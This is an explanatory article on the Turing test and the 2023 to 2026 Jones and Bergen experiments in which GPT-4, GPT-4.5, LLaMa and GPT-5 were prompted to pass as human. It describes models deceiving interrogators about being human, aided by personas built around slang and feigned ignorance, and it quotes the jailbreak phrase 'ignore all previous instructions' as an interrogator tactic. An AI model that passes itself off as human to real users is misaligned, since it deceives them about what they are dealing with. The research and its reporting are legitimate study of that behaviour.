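# Language models that pass the Turing test, and how much passing it still shows

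## What is the Turing test, and how had programs fared in it before 2025?

The Turing test is a text conversation in which a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a way to approach the question of whether machines can think, and it became the best-known benchmark of machine intelligence. The judge, or interrogator, types questions to one or more hidden participants, called witnesses, and decides from their replies whether they are people or computer programs. A program does well when interrogators take it for a person. In experiments run in 2025, interrogators chatted at the same time with a person and a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which is trained on vast quantities of text to produce text of its own. When the model was told to play a certain character, interrogators picked it as the human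 at least as often as they picked the real person.

Organisers and researchers had announced before 2025 that programs had passed the test. Whether they were right depends largely on what counts as passing, and Turing's statements allow several answers.

### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a parlour game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y. They communicate by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't recognise them by voice. The interrogator questions both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought that her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, but if she types that she is the woman, the man can type the same words.

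Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. He meant this comparison to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. Later in the paper he gave the part of B to a man, so that a computer competed against a human, which is the form of the test most people know. Some commentators have held that the machine should pose as a woman throughout. The philosopher Jack Copeland thinks this unlikely. His 2004 introduction to Turing's paper treats the man–woman game as part of the scoring, because it supplies the error rate that a computer posing as a human has to match.

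The interrogator may raise any subject. In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a move in a chess endgame. The machine is allowed to deceive. Turing's imagined witness declines to write the sonnet and pauses for about 30 seconds before giving a sum that is off by 100.

In the same paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) reads the storage figure as a billion bits, about 128 megabytes, and notes that home computers commonly had that much memory by the end of the 1990s. Programs took longer to play the game as well as Turing had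 predicted.

In January 1952 Turing described the test again in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In this version, a jury replaced the single interrogator. Its members had to judge "quite a number of times", sometimes facing a real man and sometimes a machine. The machine would pass if it fooled a "considerable proportion" of them, though Turing named no percentage.

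Experimenters have since used both of Turing's designs. In a three-party test, the 1950 design, the interrogator talks to one human and one machine and says which is the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which interrogators pick it as the human, which would be 50% if they were guessing. In a two-party test, the 1952 design, the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is human. Turing had already touched on this arrangement in 1950, when he compared the game without player B to a viva voce, an oral exam used to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it by rote.

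### Rival pass marks

The lowest pass mark in use, 30%, comes from Turing's prediction that by about 2000 computers would play well enough that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. Some organisers and commentators have taken fooling interrogators at least 30% of the time as the target, but Turing did not say that a machine which did so would have passed. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, finds four versions of the game in the 1950 paper (man against woman, machine against woman, machine against machine, machine against man). He suggests that promoters of practical tests chose the version with the 70% figure because it was the most fully specified. He reads the figure as a rough illustration of a future culture in which people would speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted.

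The broadcast gives a further reason to doubt that 30% was ever a pass mark. Diane Proudfoot points out in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that Turing said on air it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred". If Turing had counted fooling 30% of interrogators for five minutes as success, he had moved his predicted date from about 2000 to beyond 2050 in two years. He may have changed his mind, but a simpler explanation is that he was describing two different levels of performance.

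Recent experiments have mostly used 50% as the pass mark. Interrogators who cannot tell a machine from a person will be right about half the time, so accuracy at that level suggests that they cannot detect the machine. But accuracy can also fall to 50% for other reasons, such as careless interrogators. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego, whose experiments dominate the recent literature, give the example of a witness that says nothing, which leaves the interrogator to guess. A pass at 50% also means that the study found no difference from chance, and a small or sloppy study can easily miss a real difference. Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) proposes a manipulation check as one remedy, in which experimenters include a weak system to show that interrogators can detect a machine when it is detectable.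 A stricter remedy would require the machine to exceed the pass mark.

In 1950, Turing proposed comparing a machine's success with a human baseline, the rate at which men succeed in passing for women. Experimenters rarely measured that rate. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) did so in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, using 37 games without a time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Interrogators correctly identified the man and the woman in 16 games, or 43% (uncertainty range 28% to 59%), which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Turing's criterion was therefore roughly equivalent to the 50% mark, at least among these participants, but the language model tested in the study fell far short of both.

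*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that 50% should also be a ceiling, because a machine should never outperform humans at being human. On this view, a higher win rate in the simultaneous game indicates a badly run experiment. Turing's wording does not require such a ceiling. He asked only whether the machine would cause errors as often as the man does, and a skilled impostor who plays to the interrogator's expectations might well cause them more than half of the time.

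In two-party tests, "human baseline" instead means the share of games in which interrogators judge a real person to be human. It was only about two-thirds in the studies of 2023 and 2024, because interrogators who know that machines can write well begin to suspect people. A machine can therefore reach 50% in a two-party test and still be judged human clearly less often than real people are.

### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

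Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the program ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each sentence for keywords and turned the user's words into a question or a prompt to continue. Some users believed they were talking to a person. The illusion came mostly from the role, since a therapist who answers statements with questions needs to know almost nothing about the world. These conversations were hardly a test, because they had no pass mark and no human witness for comparison, but the tendency to credit a simple program with human qualities became known as the ELIZA effect.

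PARRY, a program that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues reported on in 1972, simulated a person with paranoid schizophrenia. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of interviews with the program and with real patients told the two apart in about 52% of cases, which would be a pass by the 50% standard. This test was easier than Turing's game in two ways. The psychiatrists who judged the transcripts could not ask questions of their own. The program was also imitating a patient whose illness could explain suspicious, evasive or disconnected answers, so a failure to follow the conversation could look like a symptom.

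The Loebner Prize, funded by the American businessman Hugh Loebner and held from 1991 to 2019, was the first sustained attempt to run the test as a competition. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the best program each time won a bronze medal, and two larger prizes were reserved for programs that passed. To win the silver medal, worth $25,000, a program had to fool half of the judges in a three-party test. The gold, worth $100,000, was for a more demanding version that required a robotic body. Over the years the organisers varied the length of the conversations between 5 and 25 minutes. No program won silver or gold.

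Until 1995, the rules of the early contests limited each conversation to a single topic, so judges could not ask the open-ended questions that Turing had relied on. The program that won in 1991 did so partly by imitating human typing errors. Scores stayed low even after the restriction was lifted. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* reports that the record at the time belonged to Elbot, a program that convinced 3 of 12 interrogators, one short of passing the 30% threshold.

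Another program reached that threshold in June 2014, at an event at the Royal Society in London on the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. The program, Eugene Goostman, presented itself as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Thirty judges held five-minute conversations on any subject, each comparing a hidden machine with a hidden human, and 33% of the judges took Goostman for the human. The organisers announced that a machine had passed the Turing test. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) reports that they maintained they had followed Turing's design carefully and that passing required at least 30% of the judges to recognise the machine as human. Some sources still repeat the claim. BBVA OpenMind's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*, for example, describes the event as the occasion when a machine "first passed the Turing test".

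Temtsin and colleagues object that the organisers mistook a prediction for a scoring rule. The three-party design makes this objection hard to answer, because thirty judges guessing at random would have picked the machine about fifteen times. Goostman's judges picked it about ten times, so on the whole they could tell it from a person.

The character of the boy has caused more disagreement. It clearly helped, since a teenager writing in a foreign language can misread a question or know nothing of British life without arousing much suspicion, but it is unclear from Turing's writings whether it broke the rules. Turing said in 1952 that the machine might use "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". Proudfoot takes this to cover even posing as a foreigner with a limited grasp of the language, although she denies that Goostman passed. Gonçalves instead cites a lecture of about 1951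 in which Turing described arranging a machine's experiences so that it built itself up into an intended form, and called this "a gross form of cheating". From this and similar passages, Gonçalves concludes that a valid player must not have special preparation for the test, and that nobody has yet seen a practical Turing test. That standard is hard to reconcile with Turing's permission of tricks, and it would rule out every program in this history, including the language models that came next.

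### Language models in two-party tests

By 2023 the entrants were large language models, and the experiments had moved online. The largest was "Human or Not?", a public game with about 1.5 million players. Each player chatted with a partner for two minutes, then guessed whether the partner was a person or a program. Jones and Bergen report that players were right 73% of the time when their partner was human and 60% of the time when it was a program. The programs therefore passed as human about 40% of the time, which is above the 30% mark but below 50%.

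Several features of the game favoured the machines. Each player had 20 seconds per turn, which left little time for a difficult question or a considered reply. No player was only an interrogator, so people spent part of their two minutes trying to show that they were human. They could also pretend to be programs to mislead their partner. Temtsin and colleagues regard this tactic as foreign to Turing's two-party version, in which the witness does not have to judge anyone. The game also had no weak system for comparison, so it was difficult to tell how many players were paying attention.

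Jones and Bergen tried to fix some of these faults. Their 2023 experiment ran on a public website, with a five-minute limit and clearly separate roles for interrogator and witness. They analysed 4,730 games. The machine witnesses were ELIZA and two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers gave the language models a range of persona prompts, which are instructions about what character and writing style to adopt. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 6% of games under the worst prompt and in 49.7% under the best, over 855 games. The best prompt described a young, sassy and laconic person who typed mostly in lower case, made spelling mistakes, was bad at maths and did not much care about convincing anyone.

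Human witnesses did better, at 66%. Jones and Bergen called the outcome ambiguous because GPT-4's score was above 30%, not distinguishable from 50%, and below the human baseline. The 49.7% was also the best result among many combinations of model and prompt, and the sampling method gave more games to witnesses that were doing well. The human score had problems too. Participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and some human witnesses pretended to be machines for fun, which probably lowered the score.

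Jones and Bergen ran a better-controlled follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), with 500 people recruited through Prolific, a service that supplies paid research participants. They randomly assigned each person to play one game, either as a human witness or as an interrogator questioning one of four kinds of witness. They decided in advance that a model would pass if interrogators did no better than chance against it but could still detect ELIZA. GPT-4, using a slightly adapted version of the earlier prompt, met this criterion. Interrogators judged it human in 54% of games.

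| Witness | Judged human, 2023 | Judged human, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4 (best prompt in 2023) | 49.7% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 (best prompt in 2023) | 20% | 50% |
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% |

The ELIZA results partly support the method. Interrogators in both studies detected the 1960s program nearly four times out of five, so they were not simply guessing, and those who judged GPT-4 to be human reported an average confidence of 73%. But GPT-3.5 was judged human only 20% of the time in 2023, less often than ELIZA, and 50% of the time a year later, with a revised prompt, a newer version of the model and a different pool of interrogators. The results evidently depend on a good deal besides the underlying system.

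The interrogators' choice of topics also helped the models. In the 2024 study, 36% of interrogators made small talk about personal details or daily activities, and only 13% asked about knowledge or reasoning. Questions about logic and mathematics were among the more effective, and interrogators judged correctly in 78% of the games that included them. Jones and Bergen caution that such figures are correlations, since interrogators chose their own questions. Temtsin and colleagues see the persona prompt as a descendant of Eugene Goostman. A young person who cheerfully admits to knowing little has an excuse for failing to answer knowledge questions.

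The claim that GPT-4 passed in 2024 therefore rests on the 50% mark and the manipulation check. GPT-4 failed when measured against the human baseline, since its 54% was statistically significantly lower than the 67% for humans. A newer model, GPT-4o, did better in a later replication. According to Temtsin and colleagues, interrogators identified it correctly in only 24% of 63 games.

### Two witnesses instead of one

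Jones and Bergen used a single witness in 2024 because this arrangement is easier to run and keeps the result from depending on how human a second witness happens to seem. But the verdict in a two-party test depends on how ready the interrogator is to say "human", as well as on how human the witness seems. Any machine would score 100% with an interrogator who always said "human" and zero with one who never did. Interrogators in the 2023 experiment tended to be suspicious, which lowered the scores of both people and programs.

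With a person and a machine side by side, that readiness no longer matters, because the interrogator has to call exactly one of them human. A rough calculation with the 2024 figures illustrates the effect. Suppose that an interrogator forms a separate opinion of each witness, at the rates observed in the study, and picks whichever one seems human. Where both seem human, or neither does, the interrogator tosses a coin. The machine's win rate is then 50% plus half the difference between its own score and the human score:

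win rate = 50% + (54% − 67%) / 2 = 43.5%

The score that passed the two-party test would lose in a three-party test. Under the same assumptions, the 2023 result gives a win rate of about 42%. If judges became more trusting in general and both scores rose by the same amount, the win rate would not change. The machine could reach 50% only by seeming as human as the person.

The calculation probably overstates the machine's performance, since it assumes the interrogator gains nothing from comparing the two witnesses. In a real three-party game, the interrogator can ask both witnesses the same question and compare their answers. A vague reply about a childhood home may be acceptable alone but unconvincing beside a specific one. The human witness also tries to help the interrogator, as the woman did in Turing's parlour game. However, the interrogator has to fit two conversations into a fixed time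 limit, which favours the machine, and a bored or monosyllabic human can lose to a program that gives fuller answers. Interrogators who guess at random would still give the machine a 50% win rate, so a three-party experiment needs a weak program such as ELIZA among its witnesses as much as a two-party one does.

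## What did the three-party experiments do, and what did they find?

Jones and Bergen adopted the three-party design in 2025 and again included ELIZA as the weak program. In earlier three-party experiments, interrogators had identified the machine more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen (2026) report much higher win rates for newer models, especially when the models were playing a character. Their paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in May 2026. It covers two experiments with a five-minute limit, which they had already described in a March 2025 preprint, and a third with a fifteen-minute limit.

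### How a game worked

Each game had an interrogator, a human witness and a machine witness. The software paired participants waiting in an online lobby, made one the interrogator and the other the human witness, and then selected the machine. Interrogators knew that they were talking to one person and one AI system, but not which was which.

The interface looked like an ordinary messaging app, except that the interrogator's screen had two panels side by side, one for each witness. The interrogator sent the first message in both conversations. Players could send only one message at a time, of up to 300 characters (about two or three sentences). Neither witness could see the other's conversation, so the human witness couldn't point out the machine's mistakes.

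A language model can reply almost instantly, which would reveal that it was a machine. The researchers therefore briefly delayed each machine's message, based on the number of characters in it and in the message it answered, much as a person needs time to read and type. As a result, a model that wrote short messages also replied sooner than one that wrote long ones.

Conversations ended after five minutes, or earlier if the interrogator chose, and the median game lasted 4.2 minutes. The median conversation contained eight messages, so a typical interrogator saw only about four replies from each witness before deciding.

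Interrogators then had to name one of the two witnesses as the human. They recorded their confidence on a slider, from a total guess in the middle to 100% certainty at either end, and gave a reason in their own words. The researchers did not tell them after each game whether they had been right, which limited how much they could learn from one game to the next.

The preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reproduces a game in which a participant recruited through Prolific questioned Witness A, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 playing a character, and Witness B, a real person. The interrogator chose A as the human with 87% confidence and explained, "A had human vibes. B had human imitation vibes." The game counted as a win for GPT-4.5, and the confidence rating did not affect the score.

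The preprint shows three other games, and the interrogators were wrong in all of them, with confidence between 80% and 87%. In one, the interrogator chose ELIZA over a real person and commented, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile". These examples illustrate how interrogators went wrong, but not how often. Over the two five-minute experiments, interrogators were right in 544 of 1,023 games, or 53%, though this figure is of limited use because it averages over machines that were easy to detect and machines that were not.

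### The participants

The participants in the first experiment were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who took part for course credit. Their average age was 21. After analysing the results, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 158 paid participants from Prolific, whose average age was 39. The procedure was the same apart from small changes to the models' instructions, so the second experiment tested whether the result would hold in an older, more varied group.

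Each participant played eight games in random order, four as interrogator and four as witness. Unlike players of "Human or Not?", participants had only one role in each game.

### The machines and their instructions

Jones and Bergen tested three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, which is openly available for others to run. They also tested ELIZA, using a Python reimplementation based on the original DOCTOR script.

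A language model with no instructions would fail for a trivial reason, since it would probably admit to being an AI system. Every model therefore received a prompt. The simpler of the two prompts told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied a good deal of background:

- the instructions that human participants received
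- a description of the interface
- news from after the end of the model's training data
- facts that participants could be expected to know, such as the payment on Prolific or the psychology courses then on offer at San Diego.

Models with the simpler prompt thus knew what the game was and had answers ready for some of the obvious trick questions.

The persona prompt added a character to this background, an introverted 19-year-old who was familiar with internet culture, wrote short messages full of slang and claimed to know little about most subjects. The character resembles the one in the best prompt from the 2023 experiment and gives the model the same excuse for uninformative answers.

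Jones and Bergen chose this prompt, along with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, after they performed best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven language models. They then tested the chosen combinations in new games, so a lucky run during selection could not have inflated the 2025 win rates, as it could have inflated GPT-4's best score in 2023. However, these rates are for two strong models with a strong prompt, so they don't show how other models or prompts would perform.

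GPT-4o served as a baseline in the 2025 experiments and received only the simpler prompt. Its low score therefore doesn't show how well it would have done in the three-party game with the persona prompt. It had done well in an earlier two-party experiment when it was playing a character.

Combining models and prompts produced six machine witnesses, which Jones and Bergen divided into four groups: GPT-4.5 with the persona, LLaMa with the persona, the same two models without it, and a control group of ELIZA and GPT-4o. Each participant played four games as interrogator, meeting one machine from each group, chosen at random if the group had two. No interrogator faced either persona witness more than once, and each persona witness played about twice as many games as each of the others. Random assignment avoided the uneven sampling of the 2023 experiment.

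### What the researchers predicted

Jones and Bergen preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting data so that they could not adjust them later to fit the results. Their central prediction was that the two persona witnesses would pass. A witness would pass if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. As a manipulation check, ELIZA's win rate had to be significantly below 50% for a pass to count.

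Jones and Bergen also tested a stronger hypothesis, that the persona witnesses would win significantly more than half of their games. They did not know of anyone who had made this a condition of passing. Further tests compared the models with and without the persona, and each model with ELIZA.

### Win rates in the five-minute games

| Machine witness | Undergraduates: wins | Prolific: wins | Combined win rate |
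|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 (69.2%) | 111 of 147 (75.5%) | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 49 of 108 (45.4%) | 90 of 139 (64.7%) | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 14 of 53 (26.4%) | 33 of 70 (47.1%) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 18 of 65 (27.7%) | 32 of 76 (42.1%) | 36% |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 20 of 73 (27.4%) | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 18 of 71 (25.4%) | 21% |

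The combined rates are those Jones and Bergen report. Adding up the games in the table gives figures within a percentage point of theirs.

In both populations, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the real person. The model won 111 of its 147 games with Prolific interrogators. If they had guessed by tossing a coin, it would have won about 74, and luck would rarely have moved that number by more than 12 in either direction. Among the undergraduates, it won 74 of 107 games, compared with about 54 expected from coin-tossing. Both results are significantly above 50%, so GPT-4.5 satisfied the stronger hypothesis as well as the ordinary criterion. Across both groups, interrogators recognised the real person in only 69 of its 254 games. People disagree about whether a machine that is judged human more often than real people are has passed a test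 of indistinguishability.

LLaMa's combined rate of 56% is the average of two different results. Undergraduates picked it in 45% of games, slightly less often than they picked the human witness, a difference well within the range of chance. Prolific participants picked it in 65% of games, significantly more often than the human. LLaMa therefore met the ordinary criterion in both populations but the stronger one only on Prolific.

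ELIZA's win rate was significantly below 50% in both groups, so the manipulation check succeeded. Even so, interrogators judged ELIZA, rather than the real person, to be the human in nearly a quarter of games.

The models without the persona are harder to classify. Both scored significantly below 50% among the undergraduates. On Prolific they scored 42% and 47%, which was not significantly below 50%, so they would have passed there by the ordinary criterion. Jones and Bergen conclude only that these models did not pass robustly. That caution seems right, since each model played fewer than 80 games on Prolific, too few to distinguish a moderate disadvantage from chance.

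### The effect of the persona

The same persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and LLaMa's from 38% to 56%, so it evidently helped GPT-4.5 more. The improvement appeared in both populations. Among the undergraduates, for example, GPT-4.5 went from a clearly failing 28% to 69%.

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both won significantly more often than ELIZA in both experiments. Without it, LLaMa did significantly better than ELIZA only in the Prolific experiment, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o did so in neither. All three models were far more capable than ELIZA by almost any other measure, and they had been instructed to pass for human.

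In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the research, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves what that takes. The experiment fits this explanation, since the simpler prompt stated the goal and the persona prompt also described a way to reach it. The main experiments do not show how much each part of the persona contributed, because Jones and Bergen combined the age, slang, brevity and professed ignorance in a single prompt and did not test them separately.

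### Students and Prolific workers

All six machines did worse against the undergraduates than against the Prolific participants. Across the games in the table, undergraduates identified the human 61% of the time and Prolific participants 47%. The gap was about 20 percentage points for LLaMa, with or without the persona, but six points for GPT-4.5 with the persona.

Jones and Bergen suggest that the students benefited from common ground. A student could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus, and a fellow student would know. Prolific participants had no particular place or institution in common. The prompt gave the models the course list but could hardly cover everything students know about their university. Still, undergraduates chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over a fellow student in more than two-thirds of games.

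The two groups also asked different questions. Undergraduates more often set problems in logic and mathematics, while Prolific participants more often asked about emotions or invited the witness to say something taboo. This cannot explain the whole difference in accuracy, because undergraduates were more accurate with all but one of the strategies the researchers compared. Their advantage was largest when they asked about logic and mathematics or about current events.

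After their last game, participants answered questions about themselves and their experience of AI. No characteristic, including age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use, predicted accuracy in both groups. Among the Prolific participants, accuracy was related to gender, the number of games completed as interrogator and how intelligent they considered AI to be, but none of these relationships held among the students. The students had some sense of how well they had done, while the Prolific participants' estimates of their own accuracy were unrelated to their results.

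These null findings need some care because each person judged at most four games, against machines of very different strength, which makes an individual's accuracy a crude measure of skill. The experiments would probably have detected a large advantage for frequent chatbot users in both groups, but could have failed to detect a modest one. Jones and Bergen also didn't specifically recruit experts in AI or psychology.

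### The fifteen-minute replication

Five minutes is a short time to question two witnesses, but the first two experiments gave mixed evidence on whether more time would help. Interrogators were not significantly more accurate in longer games overall, though they did better in longer games against LLaMa and worse in longer games against ELIZA. These results are hard to interpret because interrogators could stop when they liked. Someone who immediately recognized ELIZA as a machine had little reason to continue, for instance, so the longer games may have included more of the people who were confused by it.

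Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third preregistered experiment in which every game lasted fifteen minutes and nobody could end it early. They recruited 205 people through Prolific, who completed 396 games. Each person played four games, two in each role. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers replaced it with GPT-5, using the same persona prompt. They kept LLaMa and ELIZA but dropped GPT-4o and the versions without the persona.

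| Machine witness | Wins in 15-minute games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona | 89 of 150 | 59.3% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 84 of 151 | 55.6% |
| ELIZA | 16 of 95 | 16.8% |

With the extra time, the median conversation grew from 8 messages to 22, or about eleven replies from each witness instead of four. Interrogators identified the human in 83% of games against ELIZA, but in only 44% against LLaMa and 41% against GPT-5. Both language models therefore passed by the ordinary criterion.

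The evidence that GPT-5 did better than real people is weaker than the evidence for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 89 games, compared with the 75 expected by chance. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this result was at the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). LLaMa's 84 wins in 151 games were consistent with guessing.

Only LLaMa and ELIZA took part in both the five-minute and the fifteen-minute games. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% in the shorter games to 56% in the longer ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. We would expect both drops if more time helps the interrogator, but the samples are small enough that either could easily be due to chance. The difference between GPT-4.5's 76% on Prolific and GPT-5's 59% is larger, but the two models played under different time limits, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 was less convincing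 or whether GPT-4.5 would also have won less often in a longer conversation. Within the fifteen-minute games, the number of messages exchanged had no detectable effect on accuracy.

### What interrogators asked

Jones and Bergen used GPT-4o to classify the games in the five-minute experiments by the interrogator's strategies. A game could fall into several categories. Small talk was the most common, appearing in 61% of games. Interrogators asked, for example, what the witness did for a living or how their day had been. In half of the games, they probed social and emotional qualities by asking about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games. In 13%, they tested whether the witness was aware of its situation, such as the weather or what the game's interface looked like.

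Interrogators asked questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined, in only 12% of games, even counting questions about current events. The figure was 13% in the two-party experiment of 2024, so adding a second witness does not seem to have made people more likely to ask such questions.

Interrogators' verdicts were most accurate when they used one of two strategies. Some typed something strange, such as nonsense words or a random string of letters, to see how each witness would react. Others tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a language model abandon its instructions. The best-known example is "ignore all previous instructions". A person is likely to be puzzled or amused by such a message, while a model may obey it or respond unnaturally. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen point out that models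 are trained on text with many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they have plenty to imitate.

Typing nonsense might not help every interrogator beat the models. As in 2024, interrogators chose their own questions, and those who thought of a jailbreak may have been better at the game in other ways. Some may also have sent a jailbreak to confirm a suspicion they already had, in which case it did not produce their judgement. Few interrogators tried either approach, so the estimates of their accuracy are imprecise. An experiment that taught the technique to a random half of the interrogators would test whether it improves accuracy.

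### Why interrogators chose as they did

Interrogators mostly justified their verdicts by how a witness wrote and behaved in conversation. Linguistic style was the largest category of reasons, at 27%. One interrogator noticed a typing error, and another thought a witness used more "humanly" language. Another 23% concerned the dynamics of the interaction, such as a witness who kept avoiding questions or a conversation that went more smoothly than the other. Many interrogators mentioned personality or said they could just tell. Interrogators cited knowledge or reasoning much less often.

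The persona prompt suited this way of judging because its instructions about slang and short messages shaped the features that interrogators were most likely to mention. The simpler prompt left the style to the model, and the models' usual style is probably closer to what people expect from an AI system.

Interrogators' verdicts were most accurate when they gave one of two kinds of reason. The first was how a witness handled questions, as when an interrogator complained that a witness always answered with another question. The second was a witness's ignorance, and some interrogators correctly identified the human because the witness had made an error or did not know something "that any AI should know". A model using the persona could fake this clue, because the character claimed to know little. The reported accuracy may overstate how well the clue works against a model that is feigning ignorance,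 because it covers games against all six machines, and three of the language-model witnesses had no instruction to play such a character.

Other reasons sounded sensible but led to the wrong answer. In one game in the preprint, an undergraduate judged LLaMa without the persona to be the human because its answers were more specific than those of the other witness, a fellow student. An interrogator on Prolific found it "hard to guess this time" but sensed a genuine person behind the answers of GPT-4.5, also without the persona, and chose it with 80% confidence.

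The reasons interrogators gave also help to explain ELIZA's wins. Some who chose ELIZA said that the witness was sarcastic, or that they did not think an AI would be so rude. ELIZA turns statements back into questions, which can come across as evasive or rude, and these interrogators did not expect that of a modern chatbot. Others who chose ELIZA may have been careless in their judgments.

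## Do the results show that people cannot tell these models from humans?

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. People usually take a pass to mean that interrogators cannot tell the machine from a person, which is a stronger claim. A machine can pass without that claim being true if the experiment is too small or the participants are careless.

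### What the ELIZA check rules out

In the manipulation check, undergraduates found the real person in 82% of their games against ELIZA, and Prolific participants did so in 73%, so many of them must have been paying attention.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* draws a less favourable conclusion from the same result. It argues that something was wrong with the set-up if about a quarter of verdicts picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, as the human. As a rough estimate, suppose that some verdicts were pure guesses and all the others correctly identified ELIZA. About 37% of verdicts would have to be guesses to produce the undergraduates' 82% accuracy. Guessing at that rate would have hidden little skill against LLaMa with the persona, since it would only have lowered the undergraduates' accuracy from about 57% to the observed 55%.

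By the same reasoning, up to 55% of the verdicts on Prolific could have been guesses. These figures are upper limits, since some interrogators chose ELIZA for a reason, though a mistaken one, such as its rudeness. Guessing cannot explain GPT-4.5's win rate of 73%, because random verdicts pull every result towards 50%. If some interrogators guessed, the attentive ones must have chosen GPT-4.5 more than 73% of the time.

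ELIZA is very easy to tell from a human, though, so catching it shows only that interrogators could detect a large difference. The language models without the persona are a harder test. Undergraduates identified the human in 83% of games against GPT-4o, 74% against LLaMa and 72% against GPT-4.5. The same group, under the same rules, could therefore detect a modern language model that was not playing the character. These results don't show whether interrogators could also have detected a smaller difference.

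### How much the numbers leave open

LLaMa's games with the undergraduates are the best example of the problem. It won 49 of 108, or 45.4%. The usual approximation for a 95% interval, the range of true win rates reasonably compatible with that result, is:

45.4% ± 1.96 × √(0.454 × 0.546 / 108) = 36% to 55%

The interrogator is right in every game the machine loses, so the undergraduates' true accuracy could have been anywhere from 45% to 64%. That range includes pure guessing, but it also includes finding the real person nearly two times out of three, and few people would describe that as being unable to tell.

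Jones and Bergen report two different z-values for this comparison, −0.96 and −0.19. A z-value measures how far a result lies from the expected one, in units of its standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation). The counts support the first value. LLaMa won five games fewer than the 54 expected from guessing, and the standard error is about 5.2 games, which gives −0.96. The one-sided p-value is then about 0.17, but Jones and Bergen report 0.08. Both figures are above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so LLaMa passes either way, but it would have failed with 45 wins instead of 49. If the undergraduates' true accuracy had been 60%, an experiment of this size would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of failing to detect that they did better than guessing.

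The same calculation for the other results shows how much a pass can vary in strength. All eight results below meet the ordinary criterion.

| Machine witness | Interrogators | How often they found the human | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | Undergraduates | 31% | 22–40% |
| GPT-4.5, persona | Prolific | 24% | 18–31% |
| LLaMa, persona | Undergraduates | 55% | 45–64% |
| LLaMa, persona | Prolific | 35% | 27–43% |
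| LLaMa, persona | Prolific, 15 minutes | 44% | 36–52% |
| GPT-5, persona | Prolific, 15 minutes | 41% | 33–49% |
| LLaMa, no persona | Prolific | 53% | 41–65% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | Prolific | 58% | 47–69% |

For GPT-4.5 with the persona, even the top of the interval for accuracy is far below 50%, so a lack of data cannot explain the pass. For GPT-4.5 without the persona, true accuracy could have been as high as 69%, and it passes on Prolific partly because it played only 76 games there. A smaller experiment should make it harder to pass, but it makes it easier when the criterion requires only that there be no significant difference.

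These simple intervals also treat every game as independent, although the same people played repeatedly. Each interrogator met LLaMa with the persona at most once, so the repeat players in its games were human witnesses. Someone who came across as stiff or evasive could have lost to LLaMa more than once, and those losses would reflect that person as much as the model. The true uncertainty is therefore somewhat greater than the intervals in the table. The effect is probably modest for the undergraduates, because 126 of them shared the role of human witness in only 108 games against LLaMa.

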